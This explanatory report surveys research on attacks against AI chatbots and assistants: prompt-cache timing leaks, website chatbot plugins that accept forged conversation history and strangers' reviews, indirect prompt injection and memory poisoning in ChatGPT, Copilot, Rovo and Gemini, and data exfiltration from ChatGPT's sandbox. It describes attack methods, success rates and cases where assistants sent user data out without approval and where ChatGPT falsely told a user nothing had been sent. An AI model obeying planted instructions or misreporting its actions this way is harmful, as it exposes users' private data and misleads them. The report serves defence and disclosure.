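### Prompt caching and other people's text

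Long prompts take time to process, and many prompts begin the same way, as the shop's always do with its system prompt and tool descriptions. With prompt caching, the provider saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024) reports that this cuts the cost of long prompts by up to 90% and the waiting time by up to 85%. OpenAI caches suitable prompts automatically, while Anthropic's customers have to ask for caching in their requests.

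A cached prompt usually gets a faster answer. If different customers share one cache, one customer can infer from a fast answer that somebody else recently sent the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this difference to test 17 providers in September and October 2024. One of their accounts sent a long prompt of random letters. Another account then sent a prompt with the same beginning, and they compared how long the first token took to arrive with the times for completely new prompts. Nobody else could plausibly have sent the same letters, so if the second account's matching prompts were consistently faster, the two accounts had to be sharing a cache.

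Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all their customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for searching, not the chat model the researchers tested. The chat models of OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within one customer organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the results came out.

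This kind of test can confirm a guess about a prompt, but reading an unknown prompt is much harder, and Gu and colleagues could not do it in practice. An attacker would have to guess one token at a time, a single mistake would spoil everything after it, and each guess would itself enter the cache and distort later measurements. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the strength of the signal depends on the length of the matching text, model size, system load and hardware, although Gu and colleagues found no clear effect of model size. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes attacks that reconstructed other users' prompts token by token in open-source software for running models, where researchers control the conditions.

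The separation between customers can fail again when another company passes requests from the developer to the provider. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept customers' caches apart when the customers connected directly. All three shared caches between customers when requests came through OpenRouter in its default mode, because OpenRouter sent everyone's requests under its own account. Cached text turned up in all the Groq tests between accounts but only 4.8% of the OpenAI ones. Developers who used their own provider accounts through OpenRouter did not have the problem. Fahey reported it to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after receiving access.

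The problem was still present in 2026. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings they examined. They also tested five open-source programs that pass requests to providers, and none gave each customer a separate provider account by default. On one commercial route, they recovered a sequence of eight words that they had planted from a second account. This goes further than the 2024 audit, but the conditions were favourable because they had only four possible words to choose from at each position. The experiment took 258 requests, and they calculated that it would take 98,370 with 2,048 possible words at each position.

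The camping shop is in a similar position to OpenRouter, because all its customers' questions reach the provider under the shop's account. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. According to Google Cloud's documentation, each customer project has a separate Claude cache. These boundaries don't separate the shop's own customers from one another.

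The shop could stop sharing a cache between shoppers, but Sun and colleagues found a cheaper option in a simulation based on 5,713 real chat requests. Shoppers share the cache for the public beginning of the prompt, and each shopper's cache becomes separate before any private text starts. This raised the modelled cost by 1.7% to 2.5%, whereas separating the cache for the whole prompt more than doubled it. The providers they measured did not yet offer their customers an enforced way to make this split.

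## How exposed are the chatbots on ordinary websites?

A small business like the camping store rarely writes its own chatbot. It is more likely to install a plugin that adds a chat window to the site, connects it to a commercial model and gives the owner a settings page. The owner writes a system prompt or accepts the default, and leaves the rest to the plugin's developer. A mistake by that developer therefore appears on every site that uses the plugin.

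Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked for such mistakes in 17 plugins. Eight accepted whatever conversation history the visitor's browser sent. Fifteen could feed strangers' text to the model along with the site's own. The group checked how exposed live websites were to each problem, then used a simulated shop to measure how much an attacker would gain.

### The plugins and the sites that use them

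Seven of the plugins work only with WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites. The researchers searched its plugin marketplace, got 116 results, and dropped those with fewer than 50 installations, those that did something other than chat, and those that could not use the site's own data. They used search engines and comparison articles to find ten more plugins, which work on any site. They left out larger customer-service platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they expected to have fewer of these flaws, so the results don't apply to those platforms.

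Each plugin leaves recognisable code in a web page. The researchers searched for this code in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found 10,417 sites in the August 2024 edition, about 0.027% of the domains it covered. They found 17,474 in the April 2025 edition, but roughly 1,200 of those came from two plugins with no count for August 2024. *Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster from the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, covered 20 plugins and a smaller part of the web, and listed 3,094 sites.

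Some sites have chatbot code in the page but no working chatbot. In September 2024 the group visited 200 sites from the list and found a visible chatbot on 162 and a working one on 125. At that rate the August list contained about 6,500 working chatbots. Of the 37 visible chatbots that didn't answer, 13 had run out of OpenAI credit. Kaya and colleagues suspect that many owners lack the expertise to keep a chatbot running, and such owners are also unlikely to spot a security flaw in it.

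Most of the sites were small, but 783 were among the million most popular. Some belonged to local governments, universities, charities and international airports.

### Conversation history from the visitor's browser

A plugin can safely let the browser keep the conversation history if the server checks the history when the browser sends it back. None of the eight plugins that stored the history in the browser made this check. A visitor could therefore change the assistant's earlier messages or add fake ones. With seven of the eight, the visitor could also add messages under the system role, which carries more authority than the user role. The eight plugins ran on about 8,000 of the sites in the August 2024 list.

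The shop's real system prompt stays in the context, but the forged message has the same rank. The instruction hierarchy gives little protection, because models learn it from *user* messages that contradict the system prompt, and that training doesn't cover forged system messages. The shop's owner probably wouldn't notice the forgery, since none of the eight plugins showed forged messages in its dashboard at the time.

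Microsoft (2025) independently described the same weakness and noted that services such as ChatGPT and Copilot prevent it by keeping the conversation on their own servers.

Kaya and colleagues tried to obtain the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen chatbots on real sites, all using the most popular plugin, to see how much forging messages helps. A plain request worked on 1% of the chatbots, a forged assistant message on 55% and a forged system message on 56%. Using all methods, they got prompts from 219 chatbots, or 73%.

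The researchers had no copies of the real prompts to compare with, so they counted a success when an answer contained at least three sentences that read like a developer's instructions. A model could in principle make up such sentences, but that can't explain how many of the recovered prompts matched known templates. Of the recovered prompts, 76% contained most of a known template, usually one that the plugin's developer had supplied, and 31% were exact copies.

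The prompts contained few secrets. Owners had mostly added a name for the chatbot, contact details or a preferred tone. About 5% of the prompts included instructions to collect personal details from visitors. Those details also reach the model's provider and the plugin's developer, which may breach privacy law. The test is more important as evidence of how much control a forged message gives a visitor. The 1% comes from one plain request, so it doesn't show that chatbots are safe when the history is protected. The persistent agent used by Serpa and colleagues extracted a secret code from 82% of models through user messages alone.

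Testing these chatbots raises an ethical problem because their owners hadn't commissioned the work. The researchers put their contact details in every request, published a page explaining the project, and gave owners several ways to opt out. They used only their own temporary conversations and changed nothing on the sites except for adding entries to the plugins' logs. They did not ask live chatbots about their tools, because asking might have triggered a tool.

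Some plugins leaked information without any forging. Four exposed the owner's system prompt in readable form. Another, used on more than 130 sites, contacted the model's provider directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the owner's paid access key. Some chatbots also gave out email addresses and details of earlier customer-service conversations, because the owners had loaded this material into them and the plugins offered no way to filter it.

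### Customer reviews in the chatbot's knowledge

Most plugins can copy a site's pages automatically so that the chatbot can answer questions about the products. In the researchers' local tests, 15 of the 17 also copied visitors' reviews and comments. Some plugins repeat the copying at intervals, so a hostile review can stay in the document store and affect any customer who later asks about that product. At least one plugin can also read the page the customer has open, so a new review there could reach the model immediately.

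Retrieved text belongs in the tool role, which has the least authority in the instruction hierarchy. Only one of the 15 plugins put it there. Seven used the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. On a site using one of those seven, a stranger's product review has the same authority as the shop's rule on discounts. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers couldn't see which role was used. They inferred it by asking the chatbot about five products and taking the majority answer, a method that had identified the right role where they could check it.

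The researchers took 100 online shops with working chatbots, again all using the most popular plugin, and asked the chatbots about existing reviews rather than planting hostile ones on real sites. Of these shops, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. Thirteen chatbots gave details that could only have come from particular reviews.

The test shows that text written by strangers reaches the model in 13 of the 100 shops, but not that the model would follow an instruction in that text. The true number may be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers. Access to such text is also useful, since it lets a chatbot describe a complaint about a leaking tent, for example. Landerer and colleagues had earlier checked 28 sites and reported one actual case of poisoned content and two more sites at risk.

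Few visitors seem to be planting instructions for AI systems in website comments and posts so far. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, often to deter or detect automated readers. Another 17.6% came from contributors such as people posting job advertisements. Only 1.8%, or 220 cases on 81 hosts, came from visitors' comments and posts. The search relied on about 4,000 known phrases, so it would have missed instructions worded more naturally.

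Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions. The models followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials when they received plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. The plain-text figure is more relevant to website chatbots, because the programs that plugins use to copy pages mostly remove that structure.

### How much a stricter system prompt helps

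An owner can't rewrite a plugin's code but can usually edit the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues tested how much editing the prompt helps by building a simulated shop with 35 product pages from a water bottle seller. They used 11 models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google.

Each model received three system prompts in turn. The basic prompt, modelled on one that 36% of the live chatbots used, told the model to act as a helpful sales agent. The hardened prompt, modelled on one that 33% used, also told it to refuse work outside its role. The third added an explicit ban on programming.

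The simulated attacker tried to obtain the system prompt, make the chatbot write a short computer program, and make it misuse a tool, which is called tool hijacking. The program stood for any use of the model at the shop's expense. The tool was meant to post a notice in a particular staff channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, whenever a customer mentioned certain topics. The hijacking succeeded if the chatbot posted the attacker's web address in a channel that the whole organisation reads, where it could lead staff to a fake login page.

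The attacker's instructions arrived as a forged system message, a forged assistant message or an ordinary user message. Anthropic's and Google's services don't accept extra system messages, so only OpenAI's models appear in the system message column. The researchers ran every combination ten times, which is enough to show large differences but not small ones. The table gives the average number of successes out of ten.

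| Aim | System prompt | Forged system message (OpenAI only) | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the system prompt | Basic | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| | Hardened | 6.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| | Hardened, with coding ban | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Get a program written | Basic | 9.8 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| | Hardened | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| | Hardened, with coding ban | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
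| Hijack the tool | Basic | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| | Hardened | 4.0 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| | Hardened, with coding ban | 6.0 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

Hardening cost nothing and almost always stopped visitors who could send only ordinary messages from getting a program or the system prompt. It helped much less against visitors who could forge messages. A forged system message still got a program out of OpenAI's models about six times in ten with the hardened prompt, and about twice in ten with the explicit ban on programming. Owners can also ban only the misuses they think of. Serpa and colleagues recount a 2023 case in which a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a new car for a dollar, which a ban on programming would not have prevented.

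Hardening the system prompt did not reduce tool hijacking by ordinary messages, and hijacking by forged messages became more common. GPT-4o, for example, never misused the tool with the basic prompt, but with either hardened prompt it did so every time it received a forged system message. Kaya and colleagues conclude that the robustness of the system prompt and that of the tool instructions are largely separate. This makes sense, since the hardened prompts forbid work outside the chatbot's role, and posting notices is part of that role. The attacker changes only the notice's content and destination. It is less clear why hardening made some models more likely to follow a forged message, and the experiment wasn't designed to find out.

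The results also varied greatly between providers. With the basic prompt and an ordinary user message, tool hijacking succeeded on average 2% of the time for OpenAI's models, 33% for Anthropic's and 100% for Google's. These figures come from a table by Kaya and colleagues, who give the range as 20–100% in their text. They also write that ordinary messages got a program written about 20% of the time with the basic prompt, but their table gives 10%.

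Even the averages for each provider can be misleading, because models from the same provider can behave very differently. Anthropic's average of 3.3 combines a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which misused the tool every time, with two larger ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, which never did. Nearly all the programs written for ordinary users came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Results also vary by type of attack. Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at protecting the system prompt and refusing unrelated work, but worse at resisting tool hijacking. A shop therefore needs results for the exact model it uses and for the kind of attack that would hurt it.

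Tools were new on these sites. The most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April the researchers could see 144 chatbots using them. The common tools searched the web, offered calendar bookings or sent Slack notices. Another 42 chatbots had tools written by the sites' own developers, and leaked descriptions suggested that some could look up orders, query databases or help recover passwords. The researchers did not test these custom tools because doing so might have caused damage, but they expect them to be at least as vulnerable as the ready-made ones.

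### Where a plugin puts the retrieved text

In a second set of experiments, the attacker posted a comment on a product page with instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand. When an innocent customer asked about that product, the chatbot retrieved the comment along with the shop's description. The attack succeeded if the chatbot ran the search and showed the customer the links.

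The researchers varied where the retrieved text went in the context. Some plugins, probably including the most popular one, add it to the end of the system prompt, while others insert it as a separate message. The researchers also tried putting tags around the text to mark it as data. The table again shows the average number of successes out of ten.

| Position of the retrieved text | Basic prompt, no tags | Basic prompt, tags | Hardened prompt, no tags | Hardened prompt, tags |
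|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Separate system message (OpenAI only) | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant message | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| User message | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Tool message | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The tool role was the safest place overall. A separate system message with tags appears slightly better, but that row covers only OpenAI's models. For those models, the tool role with tags averaged 0.4 with the basic prompt and zero with the hardened one.

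Adding the text to the system prompt was most dangerous with some of the more capable models. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the planted comment 70% to 90% of the time when it was in the system prompt, but at most 10% of the time when it was in a tool message. OpenAI's o4-mini behaved similarly. Three smaller models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, never obeyed the comment in the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains. If so, an owner who upgrades to a better model without changing the plugin could make the chatbot easier to attack.

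Tags and hardened prompts gave mixed results. Tags reduced the attack success rate on OpenAI's models when the text was in a system message. On Google's models, they doubled it from 3.0 to 6.0 when the text was in an assistant message and the prompt was basic. When the comment was in a user message, GPT-4o ignored it with the basic prompt but obeyed it nine or ten times out of ten with the hardened prompts.

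One model was also much more vulnerable than the low averages for the tool role suggest. With a hardened prompt, tags and the tool role, none of the OpenAI or Anthropic models followed the comment in any run. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it seven times in ten, and eight times in ten when the prompt also banned programming. A shop using that model could follow every recommendation about prompts and roles and still show its customers a competitor's links.

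### Simple attacks and older models

The researchers kept the attacks in these experiments simple because they wanted to measure the effect of the plugins rather than invent stronger attacks. They wrote five versions of each attack, tried them on some of the models and kept the best. In a smaller test, blunter commands in planted comments sometimes worked about four times as often as the main wording, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the tables show.

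However, all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on current models. In the closest later test, run in June and July 2026, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues tried to make three models accept false facts partway through a conversation (*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, 2026). GPT-5.4 Mini never accepted them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did in 37.9% of the replies that followed, and GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, in 23.2%.

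Only one of the five methods in that test rewrote an earlier answer, as a visitor to a vulnerable site could. It affected 0.1% of Gemini's replies, while an explicit command to treat the falsehood as true affected 94%. The test didn't involve tools or websites, so it can't confirm or overturn the results for plugins. It does show that a forged instruction may be much more dangerous than a forged fact, and that large differences between models persisted into 2026.

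The live tests are limited in a different way, because the attempts to obtain system prompts and the check of 100 shops covered only one plugin. About 40% of the sites in the August 2024 list used that plugin. The other plugins have the same flaws in their code, but nobody has measured how often those flaws matter on the sites that use those plugins.

### What the developers fixed

Kaya and colleagues reported the unchecked history flaw to all eight developers in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own servers, which protected about 7,600 sites by April 2025. It also gave site owners stricter system prompts that forbid programming. The developer of the second most popular plugin replied that some features depend on being able to change messages. It left the flaw in place but added a warning to the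 log when a forged message arrives. The other six developers had not fixed the flaw when the study came out, which left seven vulnerable plugins on about 5,700 sites, based on the April 2025 counts.

A plugin that has to keep the history in the browser can sign it. The server computes a code from each message and a secret key, sends the code along with the message, and recomputes it when the message comes back. Without the key, a visitor can't produce a valid code for a forged message. The code also has to cover the message's role and its place in the conversation, or a visitor could relabel or rearrange genuine messages.

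In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) tested integrity checks on stored conversations with three families of models. The checks caught all 126 altered histories for each model and raised no false alarms. Older defences that look for suspicious wording flagged 35% to 50% of harmless conversations. Integrity checks avoid this because they test only whether a message is genuine, whatever it contains. They therefore can't stop a hostile instruction in a customer's genuine review.

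The developers of the two most popular plugins also received a report on the risk from reviews, and neither had acted on it. Kaya and colleagues built a prototype, UGCBuster, that a plugin could use to separate visitors' text from the shop's. Reviews usually sit in their own part of a page's code, so the program groups text by its position in the code and uses a language model to identify the groups that look like visitors' contributions, based on signs such as usernames and dates. The owner can then leave those parts out of the text given to the chatbot. On 30 pages from ten shops, UGCBuster found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page. Without the reviews, however, the chatbot can no longer tell customers what reviewers thought of a product.

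Their other prototype uses a language model to rewrite a tool's instructions so that they tell the chatbot to ignore attempts to change how it uses the tool. This cut the success of the attacks by 40% to 75%. If a model had misused the tool every time, even a 75% cut would leave one attempt in four succeeding. The study's peer reviewers also pointed out that neither prototype had been tested against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. A firmer remedy for the Slack notices is for the server itself to hold the list of permitted channels and topics and block all other posts. This is in line with the advice of Serpa and colleagues to enforce critical behaviour outside the model.

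## How can outside content turn a chatbot against its user, and how does data get out?

A personal assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot may have much more information about its user than a shop's chatbot usually does, because people tell it about their illnesses and debts, upload contracts and let it read their email. It reads the email through a connector, which gives a chatbot access to another service, such as email, files or a calendar. An attacker who can put text where the assistant will read it doesn't need the user's password, because the assistant already has permission to read the data.

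*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. The researchers pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, anyone who can write that text can try to control the model. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers also expected attackers to steal data through email assistants, spread instructions from one inbox to the next, and make attacks last by saving them in an assistant's memory.

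### The three conditions for data theft

A planted instruction can't steal anything unless the application gives it something to steal and a way to send it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together make theft possible:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

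If any of these is missing, a planted instruction may still produce a false or slanted answer, but it can't send the user's data to a stranger.

People often use an assistant to work with their private data, and untrusted content is hard to avoid. An email inbox contains both, because its messages are private and anyone can send one. It is easier to overlook that opening a web page can send data out. A web address can contain extra text, which the server at that address can record, so an assistant that can compose an address and open it can send text to whoever owns the server. Text can also leave through the address of an image that the chat window loads automatically or a link that the user clicks.

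The camping shop's assistant could meet all three conditions without any connectors. It can look up the logged-in customer's order, it reads strangers' reviews, and its chat window might load images from any website. Loading images only from the shop's own server would close that channel, but a malicious review could still make the assistant recommend a bad tent.

Willison gives 14 examples of this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025 on commercial products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel through which data got out. The models could still follow planted instructions afterwards, so the fixes protect users only if the vendor has found every such channel. Willison also warns that vendors can't protect users who combine tools from different makers, because each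 tool may supply a condition for the attack that the others lack.

### Web pages and search results

One way to keep the three conditions from occurring together is to have a separate model read the web. ChatGPT did this when the security company Tenable examined it, passing web addresses to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's saved memories or conversation. A hostile page could still influence SearchGPT, but SearchGPT held no private data that could leak.

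Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes how this separation failed. SearchGPT's answer became part of the conversation that ChatGPT, which had access to the private data, read before writing its next reply. A page could make SearchGPT include a new instruction in its answer, and ChatGPT then followed the instruction as though it came from its own side of the conversation.

This was one of seven findings:

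| Where the weakness was | Boundary that failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on web pages | SearchGPT followed instructions in a comment on a page it was summarising | A stranger's comment could change the summary |
| Search results | ChatGPT's search could return a hostile site | An ordinary question could expose the user to an attack |
| Links that carry a prompt | ChatGPT submitted the prompt without asking | One click ran a stranger's instructions |
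| Safety check on links | The check trusted a domain that could forward people to other sites | Unsafe links and images appeared in answers |
| SearchGPT's answers | ChatGPT followed instructions that SearchGPT had written | A web page could influence the model that held private data |
| Display of answers | The chat page hid some text that the model could read | The user saw an ordinary answer |
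| Saved memory | Text from SearchGPT could make ChatGPT update its memories | A leak could continue in later conversations |

Tenable showed that an attacker could use these weaknesses to put a deceptive link in a summary, steal private information and keep leaking data across conversations. It did most of the work with GPT-4o, but several demonstrations also worked with the newer GPT-5. Tenable reported all the problems to OpenAI and worked with it to fix some of them.

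The search finding is the most worrying because the victim doesn't have to choose a website or click anything. But Tenable made the test easy by building a site about its own team under an unusual name, "LLM Ninjas", and asking ChatGPT about that name. An attacker targeting people who ask about mortgages would have to compete with thousands of established sites. Tenable is right that a good search ranking is no evidence that a page is safe, but its test doesn't show how often an attack would succeed on a popular subject.

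### Documents, emails and invitations

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, which stores their documents. Its assistant, Rovo, works across both. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a guide with a hidden instruction and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tasks. Rovo suggested changes to the tasks, but it also sent the contents of Jira tasks and Confluence documents to an outside website without asking for approval. A user who returned to the chat later would have seen only the suggestions.

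The attack entered through the document and sent data out through Rovo's tool for opening web addresses, which accepted addresses that Rovo had composed itself. Administrators could turn off web search for their whole organisation, but this did not disable the tool, so the attack still worked. An administrator who had turned off web search could reasonably but wrongly have believed that Rovo no longer had access to the web.

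PromptArmor, a security company, reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number, but sent nothing more in over two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings. Customers can't fix Rovo, but they can limit the other two conditions by connecting fewer services to it and being careful about which documents they give it.

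The user in this test had to upload the hostile document, but an email arrives without the recipient doing anything. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) summarises ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025. A hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent collect information from the inbox and send it to an outside server. Radware later showed a similar attack, ZombieAgent, on ChatGPT's connectors. According to eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, the user only had to ask for help with Gmail, and the data could be stolen before the user saw the email.

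Google's assistant, Gemini, has had the same problem. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against it using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three more flaws, since fixed, one of which let hostile text reach Gemini through log records. Logs often contain text sent by outsiders, but they are easy to mistake for a company's own data because the company's software writes them.

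### Links that carry a prompt

Most major assistants let a website create a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Many "Summarize with AI" buttons work this way. The assistant receives the prompt as a message from the user, even though somebody else wrote it. Training a model to distrust web pages and tool results doesn't help here, because the model treats the prompt as the user's instruction.

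The user's main protection is the chance to read the prompt before sending it. In Microsoft's Copilot Personal, a link was supposed to fill in the prompt but not send it until the user pressed Enter. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that an undocumented option made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded.

The researchers at Varonis, a data-security company, learned about the option from Copilot. They asked why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically, and kept asking about the reasons it gave. In one refusal, Copilot described the option and the protections that had supposedly disabled it. Language models often invent details about how they work, so the description was unconfirmed until the researchers tried the option and found that it worked.

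The prompt ran in the victim's logged-in Copilot session and had access to any connected Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar or OneDrive account. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. Copilot could then send data out using its ordinary function for reading web pages, so a company monitoring its network would have seen nothing unusual. Closing the Copilot tab after the page had loaded didn't stop the attack.

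The connectors had worked as designed. In another case of the confused deputy problem, the user had allowed Copilot to read the email, and Copilot treated any request in the user's session as the user's own.

Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and applied the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

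Varonis reported two other one-click attacks on Copilot in the same year. One of them, SearchLeak, affected the search feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. SearchLeak could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so the usual advice to check where a link goes would have helped little.

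### Instructions that stay in memory

A planted instruction normally lasts for only one conversation, because a new conversation starts with a fresh context. Saved memory removes this limit by carrying facts and preferences, such as a user's job or a liking for short answers, into later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into this memory.

Memory can also give the attacker's text more authority. An instruction on a web page should have almost none when the model first reads it. But Tenable found that ChatGPT added saved memories to the system prompt, the part of the context that the model is trained to give the most authority. Once saved, the instruction looks like the user's own preference, and the original page may no longer exist when it is used.

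Varonis demonstrated this as another part of CoSnitch. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a prepared page, hidden text on the page made Copilot save an instruction to its memory, while the user received a normal summary. The saved instruction remained after the user logged out, changed the password and set up the device again. These are the usual steps after an account break-in, but they don't help here because the attacker no longer needs access to the account. Varonis calls the change permanent, but users can delete the entry in the memory settings if they realise it is there.

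In one of Varonis' examples, the saved text described a known software flaw as posing no risk. An employee who relied on Copilot might then put off an urgent update. This attack doesn't require private data or a way to send data out, so Willison's three conditions, which apply only to data theft, don't cover it.

In a demonstration, Tenable got ChatGPT to save an instruction to memory that made every later answer leak private information through the weakness in the link check. Fixing the link check would have stopped the leak but left the instruction in memory, where it could work again if an attacker found another way to get data out.

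### Two channels out of ChatGPT's code sandbox

ChatGPT can run Python code to analyse a file or draw a chart. The code runs in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, found two ways data could still get out.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes a leak through the domain name system (DNS), which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Programs in the container could look up names, even though OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections and assumed that this sealed the container. A lookup passes the requested name through a chain of servers to the one responsible for that domain. An outsider who runs that server can therefore receive a small amount of data in the name and send data back in the reply.

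Check Point Research demonstrated the flaw with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and received an assessment. The patient's identity and the assessment also went to the researchers' server. When a custom GPT legitimately sends data to an outside service, ChatGPT first shows the user what will be sent and where, and asks for approval. It did not do so here. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not.

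Check Point Research attributes this to the same mistaken assumption. The model operated as if the container could not send data out, so it did not classify the lookups as a transfer that needed approval. The researchers also used the channel to run commands in the container, and neither the commands nor their results passed through ChatGPT's usual safety checks.

The attack worked only if the victim opened the attacker's GPT or pasted in a prompt the attacker had written. This is plausible, since many people copy prompts from websites that promise better results, but it is harder to arrange than sending someone an email. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

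The other channel ran between customers. Containers sometimes need extra software, and OpenAI supplied it through an internal package service so that they wouldn't need the internet. Containers belonging to different accounts had no direct connection to each other, but they could all reach the package service and attach notes to the packages stored there. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's finding that a container in one account could read a note written from another account moments earlier. Check Point compared the service to a "shared clipboard".

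The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet lists three ways: a prompt the victim pastes, a shared conversation the victim continues, and a custom GPT. In the demonstration, the victim then sent an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, collected data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed the data to the attacker's ChatGPT session through the package service.

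The transfer used no outside server, so blocking the container's internet traffic would not have prevented it. The isolation between accounts failed because of a service that everyone's containers shared. An earlier flaw was similar but less serious. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on a security blog, all the custom GPTs that one person used at one time shared a container, so one GPT could read files meant for another. OpenAI fixed that in May 2024.

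Check Point published the cross-account finding in September 2026. The channel had stopped working by the time the researchers finished their report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service involved.

### Lockdown Mode and the preview window

OpenAI now offers a ChatGPT setting, Lockdown Mode, that closes many of the channels through which data can leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits ChatGPT to saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also turns off deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. ChatGPT may not show images in its answers.

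For connected apps on personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and actions that change something in an app when these conflict with the mode's protections. In a managed workplace, an administrator decides which apps remain available, so two people with the mode on may have different protection.

OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes the mode's limits. A planted instruction can still reach the model through a saved web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't get out, since an enabled app or an unforeseen combination of features might provide a channel. The mode doesn't change how memory works, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

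Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it removes the condition that users can most easily give up. Its restrictions are also fixed rules, so they don't depend on another AI model that an attacker could fool. Willison concluded that ChatGPT's default settings must lack strong protection against a determined attacker, but OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users. Both views can be right if few determined attackers target ordinary users, though attackers' behaviour could change even if the software does not.

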